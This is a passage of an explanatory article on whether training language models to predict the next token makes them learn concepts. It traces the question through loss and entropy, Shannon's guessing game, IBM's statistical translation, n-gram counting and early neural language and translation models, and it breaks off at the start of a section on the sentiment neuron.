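# Does predicting the next word force language models to learn concepts?

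## What next-token prediction is, and what "forces" and "concept" can mean

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers mostly through next-token prediction. The network predicts the next piece of an existing text, and a training program compares the prediction with the actual next piece, then adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

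Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, say that models learn about language and the world by predicting the next word. For example, a model that learns to finish "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" can learn that all three are flowers. Some researchers object that "flowers" follows "roses" often enough for a model to predict it using a shortcut. Others object that text alone cannot supply the meaning of "flower", however well a model predicts the word. The argument against both objections is that a model can make very good predictions only by learning abstract concepts, so prediction forces it to learn them. But "concept" and "forces" each have several senses, and people in this dispute often mean different ones.

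### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Models read text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) puts its typical size at 30,000 to 100,000. The small open model OLMo 2 1B has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that its tokens average 4.79 characters in English web text.

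Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a conditional distribution, p(next token | earlier tokens): one probability for each token in the vocabulary, all adding up to one. Training scores this distribution by a quantity called the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p, measured in bits. Certainty in the right token gives a loss of zero, and each halving of p adds one bit. For a whole text:

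loss = average over all positions of −log₂ p(actual next token | earlier tokens)

The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave the actual token, not on how it spread the rest over the wrong tokens. At the next position, the model receives the actual text so far as context, regardless of what it predicted. A procedure called gradient descent then computes which small change to each adjustable number in the network would lower the loss, and makes those changes. Nobody labels anything as a flower, because the text already contains the correct next token.

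Suppose writers continue the textbook's fragment "So long and thanks for" with "all" 44% of the time, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. Three models predict the next word. One matches these shares exactly, one gives the four words equal probability, and one gives "all" far too much probability.

| Next word | Matching model | Loss (bits) | Even model | Loss (bits) | Overconfident model | Loss (bits) |
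|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 1.18 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.60 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| your | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 5.06 |
| that | 0.08 | 3.64 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 5.64 |
| Average over many occasions | | 1.75 | | 2.00 | | 2.70 |

The overconfident model does worst even though it gives the most common continuation the highest probability. The matching model has nothing left to learn about this fragment, yet it still averages 1.75 bits. That figure is the entropy of the distribution, the uncertainty that remains because writers continue the fragment in different ways. The even model averages 0.25 bits more than this, and the overconfident model 0.95 bits more.

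### The floor under the loss

The same split holds for any text and any model. Write p for the true distribution of the next token and q for the model's. For each token, −log₂ q equals −log₂ p plus log₂(p/q). Average both sides over tokens as they really occur, and the result is

average loss = entropy of the text + excess error

The excess error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. So the loss has a minimum, and training can only reduce the excess above it. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the minimum the irreducible loss and the excess the reducible loss.

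A model can be well calibrated and still predict poorly. Imagine a model that ignores the context and always gives each word its overall frequency in English. It assigns "the" a probability of about 7%, and "the" does turn up about 7% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But it uses none of the information in the context, and this accounts for all of its excess error. If concepts help prediction at all, they help by reducing that error.

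For natural text, nobody can observe the floor directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it from web pages collected in August 2026, by fitting curves to the losses of models of many sizes. Small models with 14 million adjustable numbers averaged 1.32 bits per byte (for plain English, a byte is one character). The best model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, reached 0.48. The fitted floor is 0.46, with a range from 0.38 to 0.48. The top of that range is the best loss already achieved, since the floor cannot lie above it. The best model could therefore still improve by a tenth of a bit per byte, or by almost nothing. The case that prediction requires understanding depends a good deal on what those last fractions of a bit consist of.

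### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon made the first serious estimate of the floor in 1951, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, by testing how well English speakers could guess the next letter of an unfamiliar text. He used an alphabet of 27 symbols, the letters and the space. The subject guessed each symbol until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of attempts. In one typical run of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 right on the first attempt and needed more than five attempts for only eight. Errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the line of thought can branch.

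For the main experiment, Shannon drew 100 fifteen-letter samples from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. He also ran a similar test in which the subject already had 100 letters of context. The subject could consult letter-frequency tables and a dictionary. With 100 letters of context, 80 of 100 first guesses were right.

To convert guesses into bits, Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject who would make exactly the same guesses. Someone who has only the list of attempt numbers could recover the whole text by asking the twin to guess and stopping at the recorded attempt each time. The list therefore carries the same information as the text. Since it consists mostly of ones, it takes few bits to write down, and its entropy sets an upper bound on the entropy of the text. A separate inequality gives a lower bound. It is proved only for an ideal guesser, but Shannon's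 rough calculations suggested that it still held for human guessers. With 100 letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with about 4 bits per letter with no context.

The range is wide partly because the game produces a ranking of letters, not their probabilities. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that Shannon's subject tried to name the right letter, whereas a language model has to estimate the probability of each candidate. Cover and King later had people bet on the next letter, which reveals the probabilities they assign. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists their result as 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character, which is at the top of Shannon's range.

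Scheibner and colleagues have replayed Shannon's game with four language models. With 100 characters of context, the models' losses fall within Shannon's bounds. The losses keep falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest contexts tested, whereas Shannon took his results to suggest a plateau near 100. Losses are also much higher for poems than for web pages or Wikipedia articles. The floor on loss therefore depends on the kind of text and the amount of context, so Shannon's figures for one biography in 27 symbols are not directly comparable with the August 2026 figures for web pages.

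Shannon credited his subjects' success to an implicit knowledge of the statistics of English, gained from familiarity with its words, idioms, clichés and grammar. His subjects plainly had concepts too. The experiment measured how predictable English is to such people, but it cannot show how much of their success came from concepts rather than habits.

### Pretraining and post-training

The exercise described so far is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model that has had only this stage is called a base model, and it often just continues the text it is given. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook's chapter on post-training, cite an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and replied "The small dog crossed the road." This reply is a reasonable continuation but fails as an answer, and it doesn't show whether the model could have translated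 the phrase.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good responses. This stage still uses next-token loss, but on text that people or other models wrote for the purpose. In preference training, which follows, people or programs compare two responses. Training then adjusts the model to make the preferred response more likely. Lecture notes from Princeton's language-processing group (Princeton NLP, 2026) also count reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards the model for its results, as part of post-training.

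The claim that *prediction* forces models to learn concepts is about base models. A chat assistant's skill with a concept may come partly from training on ratings and rewards, so it is weaker evidence for the claim than the same skill in a base model. Base models are also easy to underestimate, since one that doesn't answer a question may still have learned the answer.

### Three senses of "concept"

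Kong and colleagues give an example that helps separate the senses. In the text to be completed, some people go to a nearby bar, meet friends they have not seen for a long time, and order a … The next word is probably "beer" or "cocktail". An n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short word sequences, would use only the last few words and could just as easily continue with "three course menu".

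A concept can be a **latent variable**, an unobserved fact that affects which words appear. In the statistical model that Kong and colleagues propose, each document has a hidden context, such as "friends in a bar", which makes some words more likely and others less likely. The predictor never receives this context as input, but it can estimate it from the words it has seen. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that a model could instead omit hidden contexts and let a distant word such as "bar" influence later words directly. A latent variable is therefore part of a description of the text, and including one in a good description does not by itself establish what happens inside a network.

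A concept can also be an **internal feature**. As a network processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a representation. A feature is a direction in the space of these lists (or sometimes a single number) that tracks one property of the text. For example, passages set in bars would lie further along a feature for bars than other passages. A feature counts as a concept here only if the model uses it to make predictions and it is stable across wordings. The feature for bars must respond to a pint after work as well as to the word "bar", or it only detects a word.

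Researchers check for such features with two methods. The first is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's representations of it. To build one for bar scenes, a researcher labels several thousand passages as set in a bar or not, records the model's representations of them, and trains the classifier to predict the labels. The researcher then tests it on new passages, ideally including some that never contain the word "bar". A good score shows that the representations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A powerful classifier may even compute the answer from traces of the individual words.

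An intervention tests whether the model uses the feature. The researcher leaves the text alone and changes the representation, for example by shifting it along the probe's direction away from "bar". If "beer" then becomes less probable and "three course menu" more probable, and a random shift of the same size has no such effect, the feature plays a part in the prediction. Probes are far easier to run, but without an intervention they show only that the representation contains the feature, which is half of what this sense of "concept" requires.

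Finally, a concept can be a **grounded meaning**, which is connected to things, perceptions or purposes outside text. Someone who has this concept of beer can pick out a glass of it on a table or want one. According to those who think text cannot supply meaning, a model could pass every probe and intervention for bar scenes and still lack this concept. Jurafsky and Martin expect grounding in real-world interaction to help build more powerful models. They also find text alone "remarkably useful", but its usefulness doesn't settle whether it can supply meaning.

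### Three senses of "forces"

The strictest reading is **necessity**, the claim that every model with a low enough loss has the concept. One counterexample would refute it, and its defenders have to state how low the loss must be and which models they mean. With no limit on size, a table that lists the right distribution for every possible context would have no excess error and, on most views, no concepts. Nobody will ever build one, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ contexts of ten tokens, but the claim must include a size limit to exclude it. Models with similar losses can also differ. Three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues compared had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters of context, yet the models differed considerably below 100.

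A weaker reading is **tendency**: gradient descent, on ordinary text and with ordinary networks, usually leads to the concept, even if a network could reach the same loss without it. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) uses "forced" in roughly this way. Branwen argues that training finds memorised fragments and superficial cues first because they are the easiest to learn. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would need, but it cannot store every sum on the internet, so with enough varied data it ends up learning the general method. Testing this claim about what training favours takes many training runs with different data, network sizes and random starting points. Necessity could be true but make no difference if training never gets the loss low enough for it to apply.

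Another claim is plain **occurrence**, that a particular model has the concept after pretraining. If "concept" means an internal feature, probes and interventions on that model can establish this. But that is little evidence about whether the model had to learn the concept. Another network might lack the feature, though finding it repeatedly in networks that different groups trained separately strengthens the case for a tendency.

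The strongest version of the claim is that every model with a low enough loss must have grounded meanings. The weakest is that certain base models contain internal features that hold across different wordings and affect the output. Evidence for the weakest version is much easier to find, and enthusiasts sometimes cite it as if it proved the strongest. Sceptics can make the opposite error and treat an argument against grounded meaning as proof that the features do not exist.

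## How statistical translation systems predicted words without concepts

Programs predicted the next word for decades before anyone argued that they learn concepts by doing it. In the 1970s a speech-recognition group at IBM began estimating how likely each English word is to follow the words before it, so that its recogniser could choose between phrases that sound alike. In the late 1980s the group applied the same idea to translation. Statistical translation systems of this kind dominated the field until about 2016. They stored counts and probabilities that anyone could look up, so it is fairly clear what they had and had not learned.

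### The noisy channel

Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, describe the IBM design. To translate a French sentence f, the program pretends that somebody sent an English sentence e through a noisy channel and that it came out as French. It then looks for the English sentence that most probably went in. Bayes' rule gives

p(e | f) = p(f | e) · p(e) / p(f)

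The French sentence f is fixed, so p(f) is the same for every candidate, and the program only has to find the English sentence e that maximises p(f | e) · p(e). The first factor, the translation model, is the probability that a translator would turn e into f. The second, the language model, is the probability of e occurring in English, regardless of f. The split is useful because the translation model needs translated sentence pairs, which are scarce, while the language model can learn from any English text.

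The language model is a next-word predictor. It gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the sentence. Most long sequences of words never occur twice, so the IBM group predicted each word from only the previous word (a bigram model) or the previous two (a trigram model). Brown and colleagues call such models "linguistically simpleminded", but the models were surprisingly good at putting words in order. The group shuffled the words in each of 38 short sentences and had a trigram model pick the most probable arrangement. It restored 24 sentences exactly and put the words of another eight in a different order with the same meaning.

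The model could also produce good English from gibberish. Brown and Mercer, in *Oh, yes, everything's right on schedule, Fred*, a 2013 talk about the project, recall a typing corrector they built on the same kind of model. When a colleague typed random letters into it, it produced "Politics costs Canada more than bear hunting."

### Learning which words correspond

The translation model needed probabilities for which French words go with which English ones. Nobody on the team spoke French, but they extracted about three million pairs of English and French sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. The pairs don't mark the alignments, meaning which word translates which. The team could have counted alignments to get word probabilities, or used word probabilities to work out the likely alignments, but they had neither. They started from a guess and improved both in turn, with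 a method called expectation-maximisation.

The sentence pairs "the house / la maison" and "the flower / la fleur" are enough to show how it works. The probability that "the" produces "la" is written t(la | the). There are three French words, so every t starts at 1/3. In each round, the program divides each French word among the English words in the paired sentence, in proportion to the current values of t. It then adds up the shares of each French word that each English word has received and converts the totals into new probabilities.

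In round one all the values are equal, so each French word's count is split evenly between the two English words in its pair. "The" receives a half for "la" from each pair, a half for "maison" and a half for "fleur", for a total of 2. Dividing by that total raises t(la | the) to 1/2 and lowers t(maison | the) to 1/4. "House" receives a half each for "la" and "maison", so both of its values become 1/2.

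In the second round, the model still splits "la" evenly between "the" and "house". But "maison" now has a value of 1/4 with "the" and 1/2 with "house", so the model assigns 1/3 of it to "the" and 2/3 to "house". The total for "the" is 5/3, with 1 from "la" and 1/3 each from "maison" and "fleur", so t(la | the) becomes 3/5. The total for "house" is 7/6, with 1/2 from "la" and 2/3 from "maison", so t(maison | house) becomes 4/7.

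| Probability | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t(la \| the) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| t(maison \| the) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| t(maison \| house) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| t(la \| house) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/7 |

Further rounds push t(la | the) and t(maison | house) towards 1. The program has built a small dictionary purely because "la" appears in both pairs and "maison" in only one.

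The simplest of the five translation models that the IBM group published in 1993 ignores word order. The group's 1990 system estimated which French words each English word produces, how many it produces, and where they land in the sentence. It started by treating all translations as equally likely. From 40,000 sentence pairs, it learned that "the" usually becomes "le" or "la", and that when "hear" produces a French word, that word is "bravo" 99% of the time. The pairs came from Canadian parliamentary proceedings, where English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" The 99% figure is accurate for those proceedings, but the program would use the same figure for a sentence about hearing a noise.

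In a trial on 73 new French sentences, with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, Brown and colleagues judged 48% of the translations reasonable. Mercer thought the paired French and English texts were good material for studying meaning because, as he put it in 2013, the French *is* the meaning of the English. On that view, meaning is a relation between two texts, and the program's tables could store only such relations. An alignment is a latent variable, which the program has to infer because it never observes it. But the researchers built alignments into the model in advance, and the program only filled in their values. So a predictor can infer hidden variables well without having anything that most people would call a concept.

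### Phrase tables

Tables of single words fail when several words must be translated as a unit. "To go" becomes "aller", but the IBM model had to let "go" produce "aller" and "to" produce nothing. The method in Koehn, Och and Marcu's *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (2003) became the standard remedy. Their program first aligns the words, then collects and counts every pair of word sequences whose words align only with each other. The probability of a foreign phrase given an English one is usually estimated as the number of times the two occur together, divided by the number of times the English phrase occurs (Bojar, *Approaches to MT*, lecture, 2020).

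"Phrase" here means any run of words. When Koehn and colleagues kept only the phrases that a grammarian would recognise, translations got worse, and phrases of more than three words added little. These results weakened the case that better translation would require better linguistics.

Bojar gives an example in which the method reverses the meaning of a sentence. The training data includes the Czech for "I have no dog", *Nemám žádného psa*, in which *nemám* ("I don't have") and *žádného* ("no") jointly express one negation. The system has aligned *nemám* with "I have" and *žádného* with "no". The training data also pairs *kočku* with "a cat". To translate *Nemám kočku*, "I don't have a cat", the system looks up the two pieces, joins them, and produces "I have a cat". The language model doesn't catch the error, because "I have a cat" is good English and the Czech is not part of the model's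 input. Each entry in the table came from a real translation, and nothing in the system represents whether the speaker has a cat.

### Counting at Google's scale

An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word by dividing one count by another. In a trigram model, the probability of "black" after "cat was" is the count of "cat was black" divided by the count of "cat was". Most valid sequences never occur in the training text, so their count is zero, and a single zero makes the probability of the whole sentence zero. To avoid this, n-gram models fall back on shorter sequences, a technique called backoff.

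In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) at Google took this about as far as the computers of the time allowed. They trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and got as many as 300 billion distinct n-grams. The best backoff methods of the time needed a lot of computation at that size, so the team used a crude one. If the full sequence occurs in the training text, its score is its count divided by the count of its context, meaning all the words but the last. If not, the program drops the earliest word of the context, tries again, and multiplies the result by 0.4.

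Suppose that neither "the ginger cat purred" nor "ginger cat purred" occurs, but that "purred" follows "cat" in 0.2% of cases. The score for "purred" after "the ginger cat" is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.002, or 0.00032. These scores don't add up to one across the vocabulary, so they are not probabilities, but a system that only ranks candidate translations doesn't need probabilities. Google's researchers named the method Stupid Backoff when they thought it couldn't work. With enough data, it came close to the quality of the best method. A patent application with the same title as their paper, by Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), lists as a practical advantage that the program can compute a score directly from the counts without normalising.

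The usual measure of translation quality was BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations of the same sentence. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) describe in *First Tragedy, then Parse* how Franz Och presented the Google team's results at a 2005 workshop. His chart showed BLEU rising by about the same amount with each doubling of the text, up to well over a trillion words. Some of the academics there feared that years of their research had become irrelevant. BLEU probably overrated these systems a little, since it counts matching phrases and they were built out of phrases. Still, Saphra and colleagues find the curve strikingly similar to those for neural language models. A system that only counts can therefore improve smoothly and predictably with more text, so the smooth improvement of today's models is not by itself a sign that they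 are learning concepts.

Saphra and colleagues also report that researchers spent years adding syntax and semantics to statistical translation, with no lasting result. Google's statistical system was still a phrase-based lookup table when it was retired in 2016. When Och mentioned in 2013 that the system's language model had moved from 4-grams to 5-grams, Peter Brown replied that this was "really the crude force of computers". Brown took the phrase from an anonymous reviewer, who had used it in 1988 to dismiss the IBM group's first translation paper.

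At the same event Brown and Mercer doubted that a brute-force 20-gram model would work well even with billions of documents. Liu, Min and colleagues have since built a more extreme model, *Infini-gram* (2024), which uses n-grams over 5 trillion tokens with no upper limit on n. It keeps a sorted index of every position in the text instead of a table of counts. To predict the next token, it finds the longest ending of the current context that occurs anywhere in the text and checks what followed it there. It predicted the next token of human-written text correctly 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model.

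The model predicts many tokens correctly just by looking them up, but high accuracy does not guarantee low loss. If the longest match occurs only once in the corpus, the model gives all its probability to the token that followed, and the loss is infinite when that token is wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore measured loss only after mixing the model's predictions with those of a neural network. The mixture had much lower loss than the network alone, so long exact matches evidently contain information that the network had not learned. Using the mixture to write new text could be harmful, though, because the lookup sometimes retrieves a completely irrelevant token.

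### Why counts for "cat" are no help with "dog"

Suppose the training text contains "the cat is walking in the bedroom" many times and never mentions a dog in a bedroom. A person who knows both words would expect the same sentence about a dog to be about as likely. An n-gram model counts sequences containing "cat" separately from those containing "dog", so a thousand more sentences about cats would not change any count for "dog". Brown and colleagues recognized this problem in 1990. Their translation system treated words as "unanalyzed wholes", so it learned nothing about *va* ("he goes") from sentences with *vont* ("they go").

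The IBM group later partly fixed this by sorting words into classes based on the words that appear near them, and counting classes as well as words. If "cat" and "dog" are in the same class, the counts for one can inform predictions about the other. But this scheme gives each word only one class, which can't capture the different ways "cat" resembles "dog", "tiger" and "cats".

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues offered a more flexible solution in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). Each word in the vocabulary gets a vector, a list of perhaps 30 to 100 numbers. To predict the next word, a small neural network takes the vectors of the last few words, computes a score for every word in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The vectors start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them along with the rest of the network to lower the same next-word loss.

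A toy network with a two-number vector for each word shows how training on one word can change predictions for a similar word. Let "cat" be (0.9, 0.2), "dog" (0.8, 0.3) and "although" (0.0, 0.9). The network scores "slept" as the next word by multiplying the first number by 3 and subtracting the second, which gives 2.5 after "cat", 2.1 after "dog" and −0.9 after "although". Suppose training on sentences in which cats sleep raises the 3 to 4. The score rises to 3.4 after "cat" and to 2.9 after "dog", even though no dog appeared in those sentences, and doesn't change after "although". This only works if "cat" and "dog" already have similar vectors. Training makes their vectors similar because similar words tend to follow both, so similar vectors lower the loss.

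On a corpus of about a million words, Bengio and colleagues' network beat the best n-gram model by roughly 0.3 bits per word. Its word vectors fall short of concepts in the sense of internal features that are stable across wordings, since a word has the same vector in every sentence, whether "bank" means the side of a river or a business that lends money. But these vectors, which nobody designed in, are the first thing in this history that looks like a step toward concepts.

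### From tables to networks

Neural prediction entered translation as an addition to existing statistical systems. Schwenk and Koehn (2008), in *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, kept a strong statistical system and used a neural language model only to re-rank its candidate translations. This raised the score by more than 2 BLEU points. By the rule of thumb from Och's chart, a counting model would have needed its training text doubled several times to gain as much.

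The next step was to throw the tables away. A neural translation system predicts the English one word at a time, given the whole French sentence and the English words so far:

p(e | f) = p(e₁ | f) · p(e₂ | e₁, f) · p(e₃ | e₁, e₂, f) · …

Bojar calls this "just a cleverer language model". In the designs of 2014, one network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into a list of numbers. A second, the decoder, produces the translation from that list. The system doesn't look up separate phrases, and in Bojar's example the decoder would still have the Czech negation available when it chose the English verb. These systems translated short sentences reasonably well but long ones badly. A mechanism called attention fixed this by letting the decoder use the representation of every source word at each step.

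Neural systems displaced statistical ones within about two years. Koehn (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation*, reports that only one purely neural system entered the field's main annual competition in 2015, and it lost to statistical systems. In 2016 a neural system won for almost every language pair, and by 2017 nearly all the entries were neural. Google switched to neural translation in 2016.

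Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described the new systems in much bolder terms than Bojar. Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power* quotes a 2018 talk in which Hinton said that the encoder reads a sentence and "turns it into a thought", which the decoder then turns into a sentence in the other language. He used "thought" to mean a pattern of activity in a large group of neurons, and he believed that brains work this way too. In such a system, the vector for "Tuesday" is close to the vector for "Wednesday" and far from the one for "although". Hinton added that the system has plenty of linguistic knowledge that people did not put there.

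That last point is also true of the old systems, since nobody told IBM's program that *maison* means "house". The new systems do differ in using vectors, but similar vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday show only that the two words occur in similar contexts. The description of a sentence becoming one thought fits the encoders of 2014 better than the systems that Google and others deployed, in which attention gives the decoder access to the individual words. Hinton was offering an interpretation, and in the same year the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at Google's translations and saw no understanding in them.

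### Translating between languages never seen together

In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2017), Johnson, Schuster and colleagues trained one network on many language pairs at once, adding a token at the start of each source sentence to specify the target language. One version learned from Portuguese–English and Spanish–English pairs, in both directions, but never saw a Portuguese sentence with its Spanish translation. When the researchers had it translate Portuguese sentences into Spanish, it scored about 25 BLEU points. Neural systems that translated through English in two steps scored about 31, and the single network reached that level after a little training on real Portuguese–Spanish pairs.

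A phrase table could not have translated Portuguese into Spanish this way, since it would have had no Portuguese–Spanish entries. To produce usable Spanish, the decoder needed a representation of the Portuguese sentence similar to those it had received for English sentences. Johnson and colleagues also mapped the network's representations of sentences in English, Japanese and Korean, and found that translations of the same sentence tended to lie close together. In another of their networks, some sentences lay apart from their translations, and the network translated those sentences worse.

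The evidence does not show that the network represented meaning independently of any particular language. Portuguese and Spanish share much of their vocabulary and word order, so a system could translate between them fairly well using representations that stay close to the wording. Nobody changed the representations to see whether the translations changed as predicted. Networks of this type also often produce the wrong language when given a new language pair, which would be odd if the target language were just the last step in expressing a thought. *Examining Scaling and Transfer of Language Model Architectures* (2022) found that this happens much less when a single language model translates without a separate encoder, provided it can use the entire source sentence at once. Such a model also matched the encoder–decoder design on language pairs it had trained on. Finding out whether today's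 much larger models share features across languages requires studying their internals.

### A similar objective, a different kind of model

Counting models were also minimising loss. For a model that uses only the last two words, the plain ratio of trigram counts is the prediction that minimises next-word loss on the training text. Backoff departs from this ratio only to handle sequences that the text doesn't contain. Counting models also had plenty of text. Google used 2 trillion tokens in 2007, several times the roughly 300 billion on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020.

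Next-word prediction therefore doesn't force every model to learn concepts, however much text it trains on. If it forces neural networks to learn them, the reason must lie partly in how the networks are built. An n-gram model can add a separate entry for each new sequence, and the entries don't interfere with each other. A neural network uses the same fixed set of parameters for every context, so what it learns from one sentence changes its predictions for others. Sharing parameters makes it both possible and useful for the network to treat similar cases alike.

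We can't tell from this history how much of the difference comes from sharing evidence between similar words. Between 2003 and 2016, the networks also gained more layers and the ability to use much longer contexts, and neural translators learned p(e | f) directly instead of combining two separately trained models. Schwenk and Koehn's re-ranking test isolates the effect better because the rest of the system stayed the same. But it measured translation quality, which a predictor could improve through this sharing without representing anything about what the sentence describes.

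## Why many researchers did not expect prediction to produce concepts

The counting models gave researchers one reason to doubt that better prediction would lead to concepts. Older doubts came from assumptions about where a machine could get meaning and grammar.

### Meanings supplied by hand

When the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in 1983, most AI researchers were trying to make machines reason by manipulating symbols according to rules, and Hinton's neural networks were outside the mainstream. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls assuming, like most people in AI at the time, that a machine could use words skilfully only if a human had in some sense explained their meanings to it.

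Wright assumed this about neural networks too. His article, in a passage reprinted in Nonzero, described a network designed by the computer scientist Jerome Feldman to interpret sentences such as "John threw a ball for charity." One node stands for throwing in the sense of hurling, and it connects to a node for a round object. Another stands for throwing in the sense of hosting, and it connects to a node for a dance. The word "ball" fits both readings, but only the dance node also connects to the node for charity, so the network settles on the hosting reading and suppresses the other. Wright assumed that a person who knew both senses of "throw" would set up the nodes and connect them. He now admits he isn't sure Feldman's model worked that way.

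If a machine needs such connections before it can make sense of a sentence, it's hard to see how it could learn them from sentences. By 1985, Hinton had a tiny network that learned some connections for itself, but Wright doubts that even Hinton saw in 1983 how much the approach would achieve. Wright is one journalist describing the views of a whole field, though his article from the time does reflect the assumption.

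### Grammar without statistics

The linguist Noam Chomsky had a more principled objection. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless." Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he argued that a statistical model would have to treat both as equally remote from the language. But any English speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. He concluded that knowing a language must be something other than knowing which words tend to follow which.

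This argument holds for a model that gives every unseen sequence the same score, but not for one that shares evidence between similar words. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a model on newspaper text to predict each word from the previous one using hidden word classes. It gave Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the same words in reverse order.

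Chomsky's other argument, from 1956, is harder to answer. English sentences can contain other sentences, which can contain others in turn, so an entire "either … or" can come between an "if" and its "then". Chomsky showed that no device with a fixed number of internal states, working from left to right, can produce all and only the sentences of a language with unlimited nesting. An n-gram model is a fairly weak device of this kind. In both arguments, Chomsky was making a claim about what knowledge of a language consists of, not predicting that machines would never write fluent English. A model's fluency alone therefore doesn't refute that claim.

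### The last 0.2 bits

Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, raised a doubt about quantity. They wanted a neural network to label each word in a sentence (as a noun, a person's name or the doer of an action, for example) without the features that linguists usually designed by hand. They had too few labelled examples to teach it good word vectors, so they looked for a way to train it on unlabelled text, and next-word prediction was the obvious candidate.

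In published results on English text, a model that counts character sequences of varying length had reached 1.46 bits per character, and people betting on the next character in Cover and King's study had reached 1.25. The people could use everything they knew, yet this seemed to improve their predictions by only about 0.2 bits per character over counting. That small difference gave reason to doubt that a network could learn "the grammatical structure of the English language and the nature of the world" from prediction.

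A gap of 0.2 bits per character adds up to about a billion bits over the two collections of text that Collobert and colleagues used, which contain 852 million words, or roughly 5 billion characters. Their stated worry was that the most frequent phrases largely determine the average loss, while for learning syntax a rare but legal phrase matters as much as a common one. Suppose a rule of grammar applies once in 10,000 characters and knowing it saves five bits each time. Learning it would lower the loss by only 0.0005 bits per character. Researchers would need a huge test set to detect that improvement, and the network might lower its loss more by slightly improving its predictions of common phrases like "of the".

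So Collobert and colleagues gave up on the loss and kept the text. They took windows of 11 words, mostly from Wikipedia, and replaced the middle word of each with another word from the dictionary. The network computed a score f for each window, and training reduced this penalty:

penalty = max(0, 1 − f(real window) + f(altered window))

The penalty is zero once the real window scores at least one point higher. The network never has to produce probabilities, which also saved a lot of computation with a dictionary of 100,000 words.

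In a network trained only on labelled examples, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "persuade" and "Blackstock". In a network trained for four weeks to rank windows of text, they were "Austria", "Belgium", "Germany" and other European names. Starting from vectors learned this way improved the first network on all four labelling tasks and raised its score for recognising names from 81.5 to 88.7 out of 100.

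The paper is therefore poor evidence that Collobert and colleagues expected little from text. They addressed Chomsky's point about nesting and granted that the lack of hierarchy in their method "seems a fatal flaw". They replied with an idea from Zellig Harris, Chomsky's teacher, who thought that one could discover how sentence forms are related from how acceptable people find different sentences. For instance, people find "the dog chased the cat" more acceptable than "the dog chased the theorem", and they prefer "the cat was chased by the dog" to "the theorem was chased by the dog" by a similar margin. This shared ordering is a sign that the active and passive forms are related. A network that learns to rank windows of text could in principle learn this relation. Collobert and colleagues concluded that their ranking criterion could capture a good deal of syntax and meaning, but that their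 own network was probably too limited to do so.

They were too pessimistic about the loss they had dropped, since the large models that came later learned from that same loss. The 0.2 bits was also a bad guide to how much a predictor could still improve, because it measured the distance to human performance and people are not perfect predictors. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts the best neural models at 0.99 bits per character on Wikipedia text. The human bettors' 1.25 was for a different text, but the comparison still suggests that 1.25 is a poor estimate of the lowest achievable loss.

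### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), at OpenAI, tested whether prediction could teach a network something more abstract than word similarity. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion characters in total. The network was recurrent, meaning that it read one character at a time and after each one updated a running summary of the text, stored as 4,096 numbers, or units. Training took a month on four graphics processors and reduced the loss to 1.12 bits per character.

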